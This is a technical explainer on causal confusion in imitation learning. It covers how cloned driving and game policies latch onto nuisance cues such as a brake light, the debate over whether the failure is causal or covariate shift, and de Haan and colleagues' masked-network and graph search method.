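# Finding the features an expert responds to: interventions, causal graph search and feature dropout in imitation learning

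## Imitation learning and how a policy picks up the wrong cue

Imitation learning trains a controller from examples. An expert, who may be a human driver or another program, performs the task while a computer records what the expert observes and does. A learning algorithm then uses these records to fit a policy, which is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. With this approach, nobody has to write down a formula for good driving, and the learner does not have to crash a car to learn what to avoid.

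The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the observation. Each recorded moment supplies one training pair, as a labeled photograph does for an image classifier. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and large-scale robot control still relies on it, as Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. But a cloned policy can rely on something that merely accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. This failure is called causal confusion, or causal misidentification.

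### Why copying breaks down once the policy acts

Unlike an image classifier's output, a policy's action affects what it observes next. A good driver rarely drifts toward the curb, so the recordings contain few views from near it. A policy that steers slightly wrong soon receives images unlike any it trained on. Distribution shift is the difference between the states the expert visited in the demonstrations and those the trained policy visits.

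*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can compound when a policy imitates an expert. If a policy erred with probability ε at each step in the states the expert visited, and its errors did not affect which states it reached later, a run of T steps would contain about Tε errors. But an error can lead to unfamiliar states and so to further errors, and the expected number can then reach T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, the expected number rises from about one to as many as 100. This is a worst case, though errors do grow quadratically in some problems.

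Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches, bad ones included.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

An expert query is a request for the expert's action in a state chosen by the learner. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, one of the resulting policies has an extra cost that grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert can recover from a single wrong action with little extra cost. The method requires the expert to stay available throughout training.

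*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method that needs nothing from the expert beyond the original recordings. A second network learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, while the policy trains by trial and error until that network can no longer tell them apart. Because the comparison covers the states the policy visits as well as the actions it picks, the policy is penalized for drifting off the expert's path. The drawback is that the policy has to run in the environment many times.

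### The brake light

Distribution shift explains why a cloned policy ends up in unfamiliar states, but not which inputs the policy was using. Those inputs can determine whether an unfamiliar state is harmless or fatal.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use two networks of identical design to illustrate how a policy picks up the wrong cue. Both learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a view of the dashboard and the road through the windshield, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the recordings well. On the road, the network without the dashboard drives well, but the other brakes only when the brake light is already on.

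A hypothetical example shows how well the light predicts the driver's braking. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes once for a pedestrian and holds the pedal for 30 frames, and the light in each frame shows whether the pedal was pressed one frame earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver in 998 frames. Its two errors are on the frames where the driver first presses the pedal and where the driver releases it, the only frames in which the driver's action changes. When this policy controls the car, the light is off at the start because nothing has pressed the brake. The policy therefore does not brake, and the light stays off.

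The pedestrian is a cause of the expert's action, meaning an input that would change the action if someone set its value from outside. The light is a nuisance variable, an input that correlates with the action without influencing it. In ordinary supervised learning, confusing the two would do no harm, because the light would still accompany the braking in new recordings of the same driver. The confusion causes harm in imitation learning only because the policy's own behavior breaks the correlation. De Haan and colleagues point out that sequential tasks are full of such cues, because actions affect later observations.

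A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, the question is which input features have an arrow to the expert's action. An intervention, written do(X), sets the variable X from outside instead of just observing its value. If somebody wired the brake light to a separate switch and flicked it on and off, the driver would not respond. This would show that the light doesn't cause the driver to brake, more directly than any amount of ordinary driving footage could. DAgger provides similar evidence less directly. Once the policy has failed to brake for a pedestrian and the expert has labeled that frame "brake", the data contain a case of braking with the light off.

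The distinguishing symptom of causal confusion is that extra input makes the policy perform worse when it acts, while its accuracy on held-out demonstrations stays the same or improves. Measuring that accuracy, which is the usual check, therefore doesn't reveal the problem. It does reveal a network that is too small, because such a network fits the held-out demonstrations badly as well as driving badly.

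### Planting the cue on purpose

To study this failure in a controlled setting, de Haan and colleagues took five standard tasks and added the expert's previous action to each as a cue like the brake light. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained on each task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward.

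A confounded benchmark is a task altered so that the observation includes the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, where the observation is a short list of numbers, the previous action is added as another number, at a position the learner does not know. The comparison version has random noise in that position. In the Atari games, the altered version shows the previous action as a white number in the lower left of the screen, and the comparison version leaves the screen unchanged. The networks had the same architecture in both versions and trained on the same demonstrations.

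All the cloned policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. In the comparison version, where the policy did not see the previous action, reward rose toward the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it. The problem was clearest in Pong, where the policy that saw the previous action had lower validation loss but also lower reward.

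How much the planted cue hurts depends on the set-up, and later results show less harm. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) ran cloning on 27 Atari games with and without the printed action, using single frames as input where de Haan and colleagues had used two. On a human-normalized scale, where random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%, cloning averaged 82.0% on the ordinary screens and 73.2% on the confounded ones. The medians were closer, at 46.7% and 44.1%. The cue did almost no damage on the three games from the 2019 work. With the cue, the score on Pong fell from 3.7 to 3.2, while Enduro rose from 226 to 241 and UpNDown from 3,782 to 4,221.

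Held-out accuracy was again a problem on confounded Pong. Park and colleagues set aside five expert demonstrations for validation and found that accuracy on them did not track the game score. Choosing the network that does best on held-out data, the standard defense against overfitting, therefore did not help.

### A cue that nobody planted

One possible reason for the small gap is that the ordinary screens already contain misleading cues, such as the scoreboard in Pong. Returning the ball does not depend on the score, but the score appears in every frame the expert played. Park and colleagues trained some cloned policies on ordinary Pong frames and others on frames with the score masked out, then tested both kinds with and without the mask. Their results, averaged over four runs, are on Pong's scale of −21 (every point lost) to 21.

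| Training frames | Result with score visible | Result with score masked |
|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 3.1 ± 1.4 | −15.6 ± 9.2 |
| Score masked | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 16.6 ± 0.6 |

Masking the scoreboard is a small intervention on the policy's input, so it gives better evidence than comparing two training runs. The policy trained with the score visible collapsed when the score was masked. Unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the policies trained on masked frames lost less than a point when the digits came back, and those frames were just as unfamiliar to them. Masking the scoreboard before training also raised the result from 3.1 to 16.6, which is hard to explain unless seeing the score harmed the policy.

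### Driving with a memory

The most natural extra input for a driving policy is a record of where the car has just been. This record contains useful information about speed and heading, but it also roughly reveals the driver's recent actions, so it can mislead the policy in the same way as the brake light.

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) tested this as a side experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Their policies received the front camera image and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians, and some versions of the sketch also showed the car's past path. The expert was the game's navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. The recordings included recoveries from deliberate disturbances, which gave some protection against distribution shift. Each policy then drove ten times at each of eight unfamiliar locations,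 and the game's own driver took over whenever the car was stuck for 30 seconds.

| Overhead sketch | Past path shown | Held-out prediction loss | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
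| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

An "intervention" in this table is a rescue by the game's driver, not the causal operation do(X). Wang and colleagues label the loss column "perplexity", but the values are cross-entropies, since a true perplexity cannot fall below 1. Lower values mean a better fit. The distances and rates do not convert neatly into each other, so comparing down a column is safer than comparing across a row.

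When the network that used the turning sketch could see the past path, it predicted the expert better but drove worse on every measure. The distance between rescues fell by almost half, and the rescue rate more than doubled. The north-up pair shows the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the turning-sketch results as strong evidence that causal confusion occurs in realistic driving. Wang and colleagues had attributed the result to cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data distribution. The spreads are wide, but the symptom is clear. The mechanism is an inference, because neither group altered the path during a drive to see whether the network was copying its own last action.

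### Where the puzzle stands in 2026

Robot policies have become much larger since the pre-2025 results, and many now predict a sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. The puzzle about memory remains. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe in *BPP* that most of the best robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding past ones so often makes them perform worse.

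More data does not seem to fix the problem either. Park and Levine built a simulated robot arm with scripted demonstrators that move somewhat like people, and trained on a continuous stream of new demonstrations so the policies could not overfit to a fixed dataset. Policies that saw the preceding 24 time steps as well as the current one fitted the demonstrations better, but could still do worse at the task. Park and Levine offer two explanations without choosing between them. The policy may be causally confused and repeat its previous action, or it may do worse because it has more inputs that can leave the range seen in training once it acts for itself. The noise-filled slot in the 2019 benchmarks shows that an extra input is harmless in itself, but it cannot settle which explanation is right, because noise looks the same whoever is in control and so never leaves that range.

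Sobol Mark and colleagues lean toward the second kind of answer. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot enters a fixed seven-digit code on buttons whose positions change from run to run, so it must keep track of how many it has pressed. Longer action chunks helped the network's internal features keep this count. From the expert's runs to the policy's own, the error in the count grew 2.9-fold with chunks of 50 actions, compared with 7.2-fold with chunks of 10. They then trained the network explicitly to output the number of presses so far, which is the information the task requires. The count became more accurate on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy dropped from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They attribute this to expert demonstrations covering too few of the histories a robot can produce. If they are right, identifying the expert's causes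 has limited value on its own, because a policy must also read the right variable correctly in situations the expert never got into.

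## What it means for an expert to respond to a feature

In a recording, the driver tends to brake when a pedestrian is present and also when the car's own brake light is on. Removing the pedestrian could change whether the driver brakes, but switching off the light would not.

A pedestrian is in the road at half of the time steps, and whether one is there stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The expert brakes exactly when the pedestrian is there, and the light shows the driver's previous action. The car's actions don't affect the pedestrian.

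| Pedestrian | Light | Expert brakes? | Share of recorded frames | Share when a light-following policy drives, starting with the light off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | Yes | 45% | 0% |
| Present | Off | Yes | 5% | 50% |
| Absent | On | No | 5% | 0% |
| Absent | Off | No | 45% | 50% |

A policy that follows the light matches the expert in the first and last rows, which make up 90% of the recording. When it drives, it never brakes, so it matches the expert only while the road is empty, which is 50% of the time. It encounters a pedestrian while the light is off ten times as often as the expert did.

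### Seeing a value and setting it

Researchers write p(A | X = x) for the probability of action A when X happens to equal x, and p(A | do(X = x)) for its probability when someone sets X to x. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places the two on separate layers of a hierarchy and calls them seeing and doing. In the example, p(brake | light on) is 0.9, but p(brake | do(light on)) is 0.5 because the expert brakes only for the pedestrian.

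An expert usually sees many features at once, so the exact definition involves setting all of them together. Feature i is a cause of the expert's action A if there are two settings of the full list of features, x and x′, that differ only in feature i and for which p(A | do(X = x)) differs from p(A | do(X = x′)). If no such pair exists, the expert does not respond to feature i, however well it predicts the action.

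Holding the other features fixed matters because a feature can affect the expert's action without predicting it on its own. Suppose an expert turns on the headlights when exactly one of two switches is up. If a separate fair coin flip sets each switch, the headlights come on half the time whether the first switch is up or down, and the same is true of the second, so neither switch predicts the action by itself. But moving either switch while the other stays fixed always changes the expert's action.

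De Haan and colleagues apply the same idea to distribution shift. They treat any shift in the features X as an intervention on them, and conclude that a policy that correctly models p(A | do(X)) is robust to such shifts.

### Why the right answers require the right graph

Could a model predict the expert's reaction to every intervention and still be wrong about which features the expert uses? De Haan and colleagues prove that it could not, given three premises:

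1. The world has a particular shape. The past, written Z, consists of the previous features and the previous action, and it influences every current feature. Some of the current features influence the expert's action, and nothing else does except random noise.
2. The learner's model has a graph of the same shape and is faithful to it. Faithfulness, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) define it in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, means that variables are independent only where the graph implies that they are.
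3. The learner's model and the expert's agree on p(A | do(X = x)) for every action and every setting x.

It follows that the two graphs are identical. Setting all the features from outside cuts the arrows from Z into them, so the only arrows that still lead to the action come from the features. The action is then independent of any feature without an arrow to it and, by faithfulness, depends on every feature with one. Since p(A | do(X)) is the same in both models, the same features have arrows to the action in both graphs, and graphs of this shape can differ only in those arrows.

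The proposition states the faithfulness assumption only for the learner, but the proof also requires it for the expert's model. Otherwise the expert's graph could contain an arrow from a feature that the expert's rule ignores. Faithfulness must also exclude cases like the two coin-flipped switches, where each switch is a cause of the action but independent of it. The definition above covers the switches without assuming faithfulness, because it changes one feature at a time.

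The result shows that a model needs the right graph to give the right answers, but the right graph is not sufficient. A model can correctly include the pedestrian in its graph and still predict that the driver speeds up. The third premise also covers every setting of the features, including combinations that never occur in the recordings, and the proof gives no method for finding out what the expert would do in those cases.

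### Why recordings alone may not reveal the graph

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the causal graph from recorded data by testing which variables are independent of each other. The PC algorithm, a standard one, would draw an arrow from a feature to the action if the feature still carries information about the action once the past is known.

This test works in the pedestrian example. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The mutual information with the expert's action is 1 bit for the pedestrian and 0.53 bits for the light. Given the past, the light adds no information about the action, because it only repeats the last action. The pedestrian still adds 0.47 bits, because the pedestrian may have just arrived or left.

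De Haan and colleagues tried the test on confounded MountainCar, and it failed.

| Feature | Information shared with the action (bits) | The same, given the past (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Nuisance variable (previous action) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

By the first column, the nuisance variable predicts the action better than one of the real causes does. In the second column, all three values are close to zero, so we would conclude from this test that the expert responds to none of the variables. The small differences between the values don't identify the causes either. The nuisance variable is a copy of the previous action, which is part of the past, so its true value in the second column must be zero. The 0.027 is therefore estimation error, and both causes score below it.

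The test fails because MountainCar's physics is almost deterministic. The car's last position, speed and push determine its current position and speed, so someone who knows the past learns nothing new from the present. De Haan and colleagues point out that the same is true of anything that never changes, such as the car's frame in a camera image or a goal that stays fixed throughout a task. The test would reject such a goal even if it is the most important cause of the expert's actions.

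In MountainCar, the recorded action is independent of the car's position given the past, even though the graph has an arrow from position to action. This violates faithfulness, which the proposition also assumes, but the proof uses that assumption only after someone has set the features from outside. The past then no longer determines the features, so a feature the expert uses can vary by itself and its effect becomes visible. Because the same expert can violate faithfulness in the recordings and satisfy it under intervention, de Haan and colleagues go on to query the expert or run candidate policies.

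### Is this a causal problem at all?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that the learned policy fails because of covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes between training and use while the right answer to each input stays the same. The policy's actions affect its later inputs, and this feedback makes the shift severe.

De Haan and colleagues call the past, Z, a confounder, meaning a common cause that can make two variables correlate when neither influences the other. Spencer and colleagues reply that Z is fully observed, and they apply the textbook test that the features and the action are unconfounded if p(A | X) equals p(A | do(X)). In the pedestrian example, these probabilities are equal as long as X includes both features. When the pedestrian is present and the light is off, the expert always brakes, whether the light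 is off by chance or because somebody switched it off. The earlier gap between 0.9 and 0.5 appeared only because that comparison left out the pedestrian.

If seeing and setting give the same answer, ordinary recordings contain everything the learner needs, and cloning will recover the expert's policy given unlimited data that covers every situation and a network that can represent the policy. In the example, following the light is wrong in 10% of recorded frames and following the pedestrian is never wrong, so with enough data cloning learns to follow the pedestrian without using any causal information. On this view, failures come from too little data or from a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. For instance, in a recording with only 20 transitions between steps, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the pedestrian never arrives or leaves. If that happens, the light and the pedestrian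 agree throughout, and no analysis of that recording could determine which one the expert follows.

Spencer and colleagues ran plain cloning on standard tasks, with 25 expert runs and seven random seeds. It scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. These are the ordinary versions of the tasks, so the scores don't directly test cloning on the confounded versions. But they also report that when they repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had found cloning weak, they got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different kinds of model.

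### What knowing the causes adds

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, suggest that cloning should aim to match p(A | do(X)) instead of p(A | X), using the brake light as their example. Their argument is correct for the light considered alone. It does not answer Spencer and colleagues, because when the policy also sees the pedestrian, the two distributions are equal wherever the recordings have data.

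A better reply is that the causal graph can tell a learner what the expert would do in situations missing from the recordings. Suppose a recording contains no frame with the pedestrian present and the light off. Then p(A | X) is undefined in that situation, which matters because of covariate shift: the light-following policy will spend half its time there. A learner that knows the light is not a cause can infer that the expert would do the same thing as with the pedestrian present and the light on. Spencer and colleagues accept that the search proposed by de Haan and colleagues can need far fewer expert queries than DAgger, but they object to its needing an expert at all.

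The other reply is that a learner often sees less than the expert did. Suppose the learner's detector is right about the pedestrian 80% of the time, with independent errors, and it reports a pedestrian while the light is off. In the recordings, when the light is off, there is a 10% chance that the pedestrian is there now. Combining this with the detector's report gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a pedestrian and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an empty road. The expert therefore brakes in only 31% of such frames, and the best prediction is not to brake. By the same calculation, the expert brakes in 69% of the frames where the light is on and the detector reports an empty road. The most accurate predictor therefore predicts braking exactly when the light is on, and more data will not change that. It would rely on the detector instead only if the detector were right more than 90% of the time.

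The light stops being informative once this policy drives, because it then shows what the policy did rather than what the expert saw. When the light is off and the detector reports a pedestrian, the chance that the expert would brake rises from 31% to 80%. A policy that used only the detector would agree with the expert in 80% of steps, both in the recording and on the road. The policy that follows the light agrees in 90% of steps in the recording but only 50% on the road. Sampling actions from the predicted probabilities would keep it from getting stuck, but agreement on the road would still be only 68%.

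Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found similarly abrupt failures in a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which lever is correct, but the learner only gets unreliable feedback after each pull. At some noise levels, a learner trained only on recordings of the expert eventually matched the expert. When the noise changed slightly, it could instead pick a lever at random and keep pulling it, succeeding a fifth of the time even after 2,000 steps of feedback. It failed because it treated its own first pull as evidence of what the expert knew. A learner that treated its own pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the first learner's mistake a delusion and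 note that it arises only when there are hidden common causes.

The case of the unreliable detector is therefore not covariate shift in the strict sense, since the right answer to the same input has changed. The pedestrian has become a hidden confounder, a different problem that Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) analyze in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. Spencer and colleagues agree that hidden confounders would cause failure even with unlimited data. Oddly, neither of the learner's inputs meets the definition of a cause here, because the expert watches the road and not the learner's detector. The definition is only useful for features that the expert and the learner share.

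Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) make much the same distinction in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. If nothing is hidden, they write, the recordings determine the expert's policy. They treat poor coverage and hidden confounding as faults that need different repairs, and prove that reweighting the recorded observations cannot remove hidden confounding. The detector example shows why. For every combination of detector report and light, the expert's most common action is the one the light indicates, and reweighting the combinations does not change that. Choosing the right variables does not repair poor coverage either. With a suitable set of variables, their cloned policy reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a simulated maze, but only 71.2% in a larger one, because small errors carried it away from the demonstrated path.

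Researchers still disagree about which fault causes the failures seen in practice. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light as a case of hidden confounding, in which the road hazard causes both the braking and the light. That explanation fits a learner that cannot see the hazard well, but in the original example the pedestrian is clearly visible through the windshield. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to limited data or limited models. Limited data is unlikely to explain why Park and Levine's policies with memory could do worse, since they never ran out of new demonstrations.

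### Copies, rare causes and habits

Real recordings probably contain some features that are harder to classify. Suppose a dashboard shows speed on two dials, one in miles per hour and one in kilometers per hour, and the driver reads only the miles. Setting the dials separately would show that only the miles dial affects the driver's actions. Neither recordings nor running a policy can show this, because the dials always show the same speed. A policy that reads the kilometers by mistake drives just as well, as long as both dials work.

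If a driver brakes when either of two warning lamps is on, both lamps are causes, because each changes the action when the other is off. But if the lamps usually come on together, an experimenter who switches off one at a time will see no change and may wrongly dismiss both.

A feature can also be a cause but rarely affect the action. Suppose the driver pulls over when the oil lamp comes on, which happens in one frame in 10,000. The definition requires only one pair of settings that makes a difference, so the lamp is as much a cause as the pedestrian. But its mutual information with the action is at most 0.0015 bits, about an eighteenth of the estimation error in the MountainCar results, and a policy that ignores it may lose only 0.01% in accuracy. A method that works from limited data has to judge how much a feature matters on average. That average depends on who is driving, because the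 lamp may come on often under a policy that mistreats the engine even if it rarely does under a careful expert.

Experts can also respond to things that do not help them. Suppose a driver always slows down at a billboard out of habit, because there used to be a school crossing next to it. Removing the billboard would change what the driver does, so it is a cause of the expert's action, even though the task doesn't require responding to it. A learner that correctly identifies the causes of the expert's actions will slow down there too, and asking the expert will confirm that this is correct imitation. Comparing returns could instead favor a policy that ignores the billboard, since it arrives sooner.

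De Haan and colleagues largely treat them as the same, and at one point write of "optimal/expert actions". This is reasonable for their benchmarks, where the experts were trained on reward, although such training does not guarantee that a program ignores everything irrelevant. Pfrommer and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert attends only to observations that derive from the underlying state of the system. This rules out an expert fooled by a display with no connection to that state, but not an expert who responds to the billboard, if the billboard is part of the state.

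An expert can also ignore a feature that the task requires. A driver who never drifts out of the lane may pay no attention to a lane-departure warning. A less skilled policy would benefit from the warning, so dropping every feature that the expert ignores could remove an input that the policy needs.

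## One network trained for every candidate graph

If we don't know which features the expert responds to, we can train a policy for every possible set of features and then find out which policy works. Each of n features either influences the expert's action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. De Haan and colleagues write each set as a candidate graph, or mask, which is a vector G of n zeros and ones, with a one for every feature that has an arrow to the action.

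Training a separate network for each mask should give the best fit, because each network's task would be fairly simple. Covert, Lundberg and Lee make this point in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which covers methods that explain a model by removing its inputs. But each added feature doubles the number of networks needed. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network, the graph-parameterized policy, which takes the mask as part of its input and so provides a policy for every mask.

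### How the training works

Each training step is ordinary behavioral cloning with a mask added:

1. Take an observation X and the expert's action A from the demonstrations.
2. Flip a fair coin for each feature to get a mask G. All 2ⁿ masks are then equally likely.
3. Multiply X by G, feature by feature. The result, written X ⊙ G, keeps the features marked with a one and has zeros everywhere else.
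4. Append the mask, which gives a list of 2n numbers, [X ⊙ G, G].
5. Feed this list to the network f, compare its output with A, and adjust the network to reduce the error.

The error measure ℓ is squared error for continuous actions, as in Hopper, and cross-entropy for a choice among a few actions, as in MountainCar and the Atari games. Over many steps, the training minimizes the cloning loss averaged over masks:

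E_G[ ℓ( f([X ⊙ G, G]), A ) ]

To run the policy for one particular graph, we hold G fixed and feed in observations as usual.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee prove that if training reaches the optimum and the masks are independent of the data, such a network makes the best prediction possible from the visible features alone for each mask. In the earlier pedestrian example, when the mask shows only the light, the network predicts a 90% chance of braking if the light is on and 10% if it is off. When the mask hides both features, the network predicts 50%. When the pedestrian is visible, the prediction is always right, whether or not the light is visible too.

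Training the network doesn't identify which features cause the expert's actions. Comparing the policies' losses wouldn't either, because adding a feature never worsens the best achievable fit to the recordings. De Haan and colleagues choose among the policies afterwards, using either the expert's answers or episode returns.

### Why the mask is an input

Suppose the network received only X ⊙ G. A zero could then mean that the mask hides the feature, or that the feature's real value is zero. MountainCar's simulator numbers its three actions 0, 1 and 2, and 0 means "push left". Without the mask, a previous push to the left would look exactly like a hidden previous action, and the network would have to respond to both in the same way. With the mask attached, the inputs differ in the last place:

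- Previous action visible, and it was "push left": [−0.5, 0.02, 0, 1, 1, 1]
- Previous action hidden: [−0.5, 0.02, 0, 1, 1, 0]

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), on measuring each input's contribution to a prediction, gives the same reason for adding the mask. In *Knockout*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead mark a missing feature with a placeholder outside its normal range, such as −1 for a value between 0 and 1. In their simulations, this generally gave more accurate predictions than filling the gap with the feature's average. For images, however, they found that out-of-range placeholders could make training unstable, and they recommend using zeros or the average image.

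### Three features, eight policies

Confounded MountainCar has three features: the car's position, its speed and the previous action. One network therefore contains eight policies.

| Mask | Visible features | What the policy has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | None | Can only repeat the expert's most common action |
| 100 | Position | Cannot tell which way the car is moving |
| 010 | Speed | Can push whichever way the car is moving |
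| 001 | Previous action | Can only react to its own last push |
| 110 | Position, speed | The expert's actual inputs |
| 101 | Position, previous action | Must guess the direction of travel from the last push |
| 011 | Speed, previous action | Does not know where the car is |
| 111 | All three | The same inputs as ordinary cloning on this task |

In the MountainCar code that de Haan and colleagues released, this network is small, with six inputs, three hidden layers of 50 units, and one output per action. The ordinary cloning network has two hidden layers and trains for half as long. The masked network trains on 600,000 examples, each with a fresh mask, so each of the eight masks gets about 75,000. By default, these examples come from only 300 recorded moments, so each mask is applied to each moment about 250 times. The code then runs each of the eight policies for 20 episodes, and no clever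 search is necessary because that is only 160 episodes in total.

### Scoring features instead of graphs

Listing the graphs soon becomes impractical. Hopper's observation has 14 numbers, which gives 16,384 masks. De Haan and colleagues use an image encoder to compute features from the screen, 30 for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Thirty features give about 1.07 billion masks, and 50 give about 1.13 quadrillion. At one second per trial, trying each mask once would take 34 years for Pong and 36 million years for UpNDown.

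Their way around this is to assume that a graph's score is a sum of contributions from its features:

score(G) = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + b

The weight wᵢ is the amount that showing feature i adds to the score. There are now only 31 unknown numbers for Pong and 51 for UpNDown, and each trial provides information about all of them.

The search starts with every weight at zero, so each feature has an even chance of being visible. It draws a mask, scores the corresponding policy, and fits the weights by linear regression to all the masks and scores so far. In the next mask, each feature i is visible independently with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the temperature τ controls how much the search explores. At the end, the search keeps the features with positive weights.

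Suppose the weights in MountainCar have reached 20 for position, 25 for speed and −15 for the previous action. With τ = 10, the value in the released code, the next mask includes these features with probabilities 0.88, 0.92 and 0.18. The search tries the correct mask, 110, about two-thirds of the time. With τ = 1 it would try that mask almost every time, which is risky when the weights are based on a few noisy runs.

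### Where the coin flips come from

De Haan and colleagues derive this sampling rule from soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that favors better choices without always taking the best one. They treat choosing a graph G as a one-step task whose reward is the graph's log-likelihood plus the log of its prior probability. When they score graphs by running policies, they take the likelihood to be proportional to the exponential of the return. If all graphs have the same prior probability, the reward equals the return up to an additive constant.

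The aim is to find the distribution π over graphs that maximizes

E_π[reward(G)] + τH(π)

Here H(π) is the entropy of π, which is larger when π spreads its probability over more graphs. (The paper's appendix prints "argmin" in front of this expression, but the derivation requires a maximum.) Let Q(G) be the expected reward for picking G. The expression equals a constant minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between π and a distribution proportional to exp(Q(G)/τ). The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the expression is largest when π(G) ∝ exp(Q(G)/τ).

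If Q is the linear score above, the exponential of the sum becomes a product with one factor per feature, and the constant b cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Each feature is therefore visible or hidden independently of the others. Feature i contributes a factor of exp(wᵢ/τ) if visible and 1 if hidden, so it is visible with probability exp(wᵢ/τ)/(1 + exp(wᵢ/τ)), which is σ(wᵢ/τ).

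Is it reasonable to treat the features as independent? De Haan and colleagues argue that it is, because the search returns a single graph in the end, and a distribution concentrated on one graph is always independent. This is true of the final answer, but a linear score can still mislead the search along the way. Consider these hypothetical returns:

| | Light hidden | Light visible |
|---|---|---|
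| Pedestrian hidden | 0 | 60 |
| Pedestrian visible | 100 | 80 |

Showing the light raises the return when the pedestrian is hidden but lowers it when the pedestrian is visible. If the search tries all four masks equally often, showing the light appears to add 20 on average, so the search would keep it and end with a return of 80. But showing the pedestrian appears to add 60, so later masks will nearly always include the pedestrian. Once more than three-quarters of all trials include the pedestrian, the light's weight turns negative and the search drops it. Redrawing masks from the updated weights can therefore correct the mistake, but only if the search runs for long enough.

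### Sampling graphs that fit the demonstrations

When fair coin flips choose the masks, much of the training uses masks that hide something essential. De Haan and colleagues also tried learning which masks to focus on. Bayes' rule gives the probability of every graph after seeing the demonstrations, but the exact calculation is intractable. They instead use variational inference, which picks a manageable family of distributions and searches it for the one closest to the exact answer.

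Their distribution over masks first draws a latent vector U from a standard normal distribution. A network turns U into n probabilities, and a coin flip with each probability sets one entry of the mask. Because all the probabilities depend on the same U, the distribution can represent patterns such as "position and speed together, or neither", which independent coin flips alone cannot.

A coin flip has no useful gradient, so the usual training method can't tell how to change the probabilities. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces each flip with a smooth approximation during training. The policy network and the mask distribution then train together to maximize a sum of three terms:

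- **Fit:** the log-probability of the expert's actions, given the masked observations.
- **Entropy:** a reward for keeping many graphs in play, which stops the distribution from collapsing onto one. The entropy of G is hard to compute directly, so they maximize a lower bound on it. This uses another network that tries to recover U from the mask.
- **Prior:** a preference for graphs with fewer causes.

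The prior matters a great deal because the fit alone gives no reason to leave out a nuisance variable. The paper describes a sparsity prior that prefers fewer causes, but the formula in the appendix is missing a minus sign. It makes p(G) proportional to exp(number of causes), so each extra cause makes a graph about 2.7 times as probable. With three features, the graph with every arrow is about 20 times as probable as the graph with none. The first version of the paper, from May 2019, has the same formula. The released code covers only uniform sampling, so we can't tell from it which sign the experiments used.

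After training, the search starts from the learned distribution instead of even odds. This helped in the early trials on MountainCar, but on Hopper, de Haan and colleagues report at most a minor advantage over uniform sampling. They also found the learned distribution hard to train as the number of features grew, and left it out of the Atari experiments. They conclude that the choice of starting distribution matters little and that most of the benefit comes from the search.

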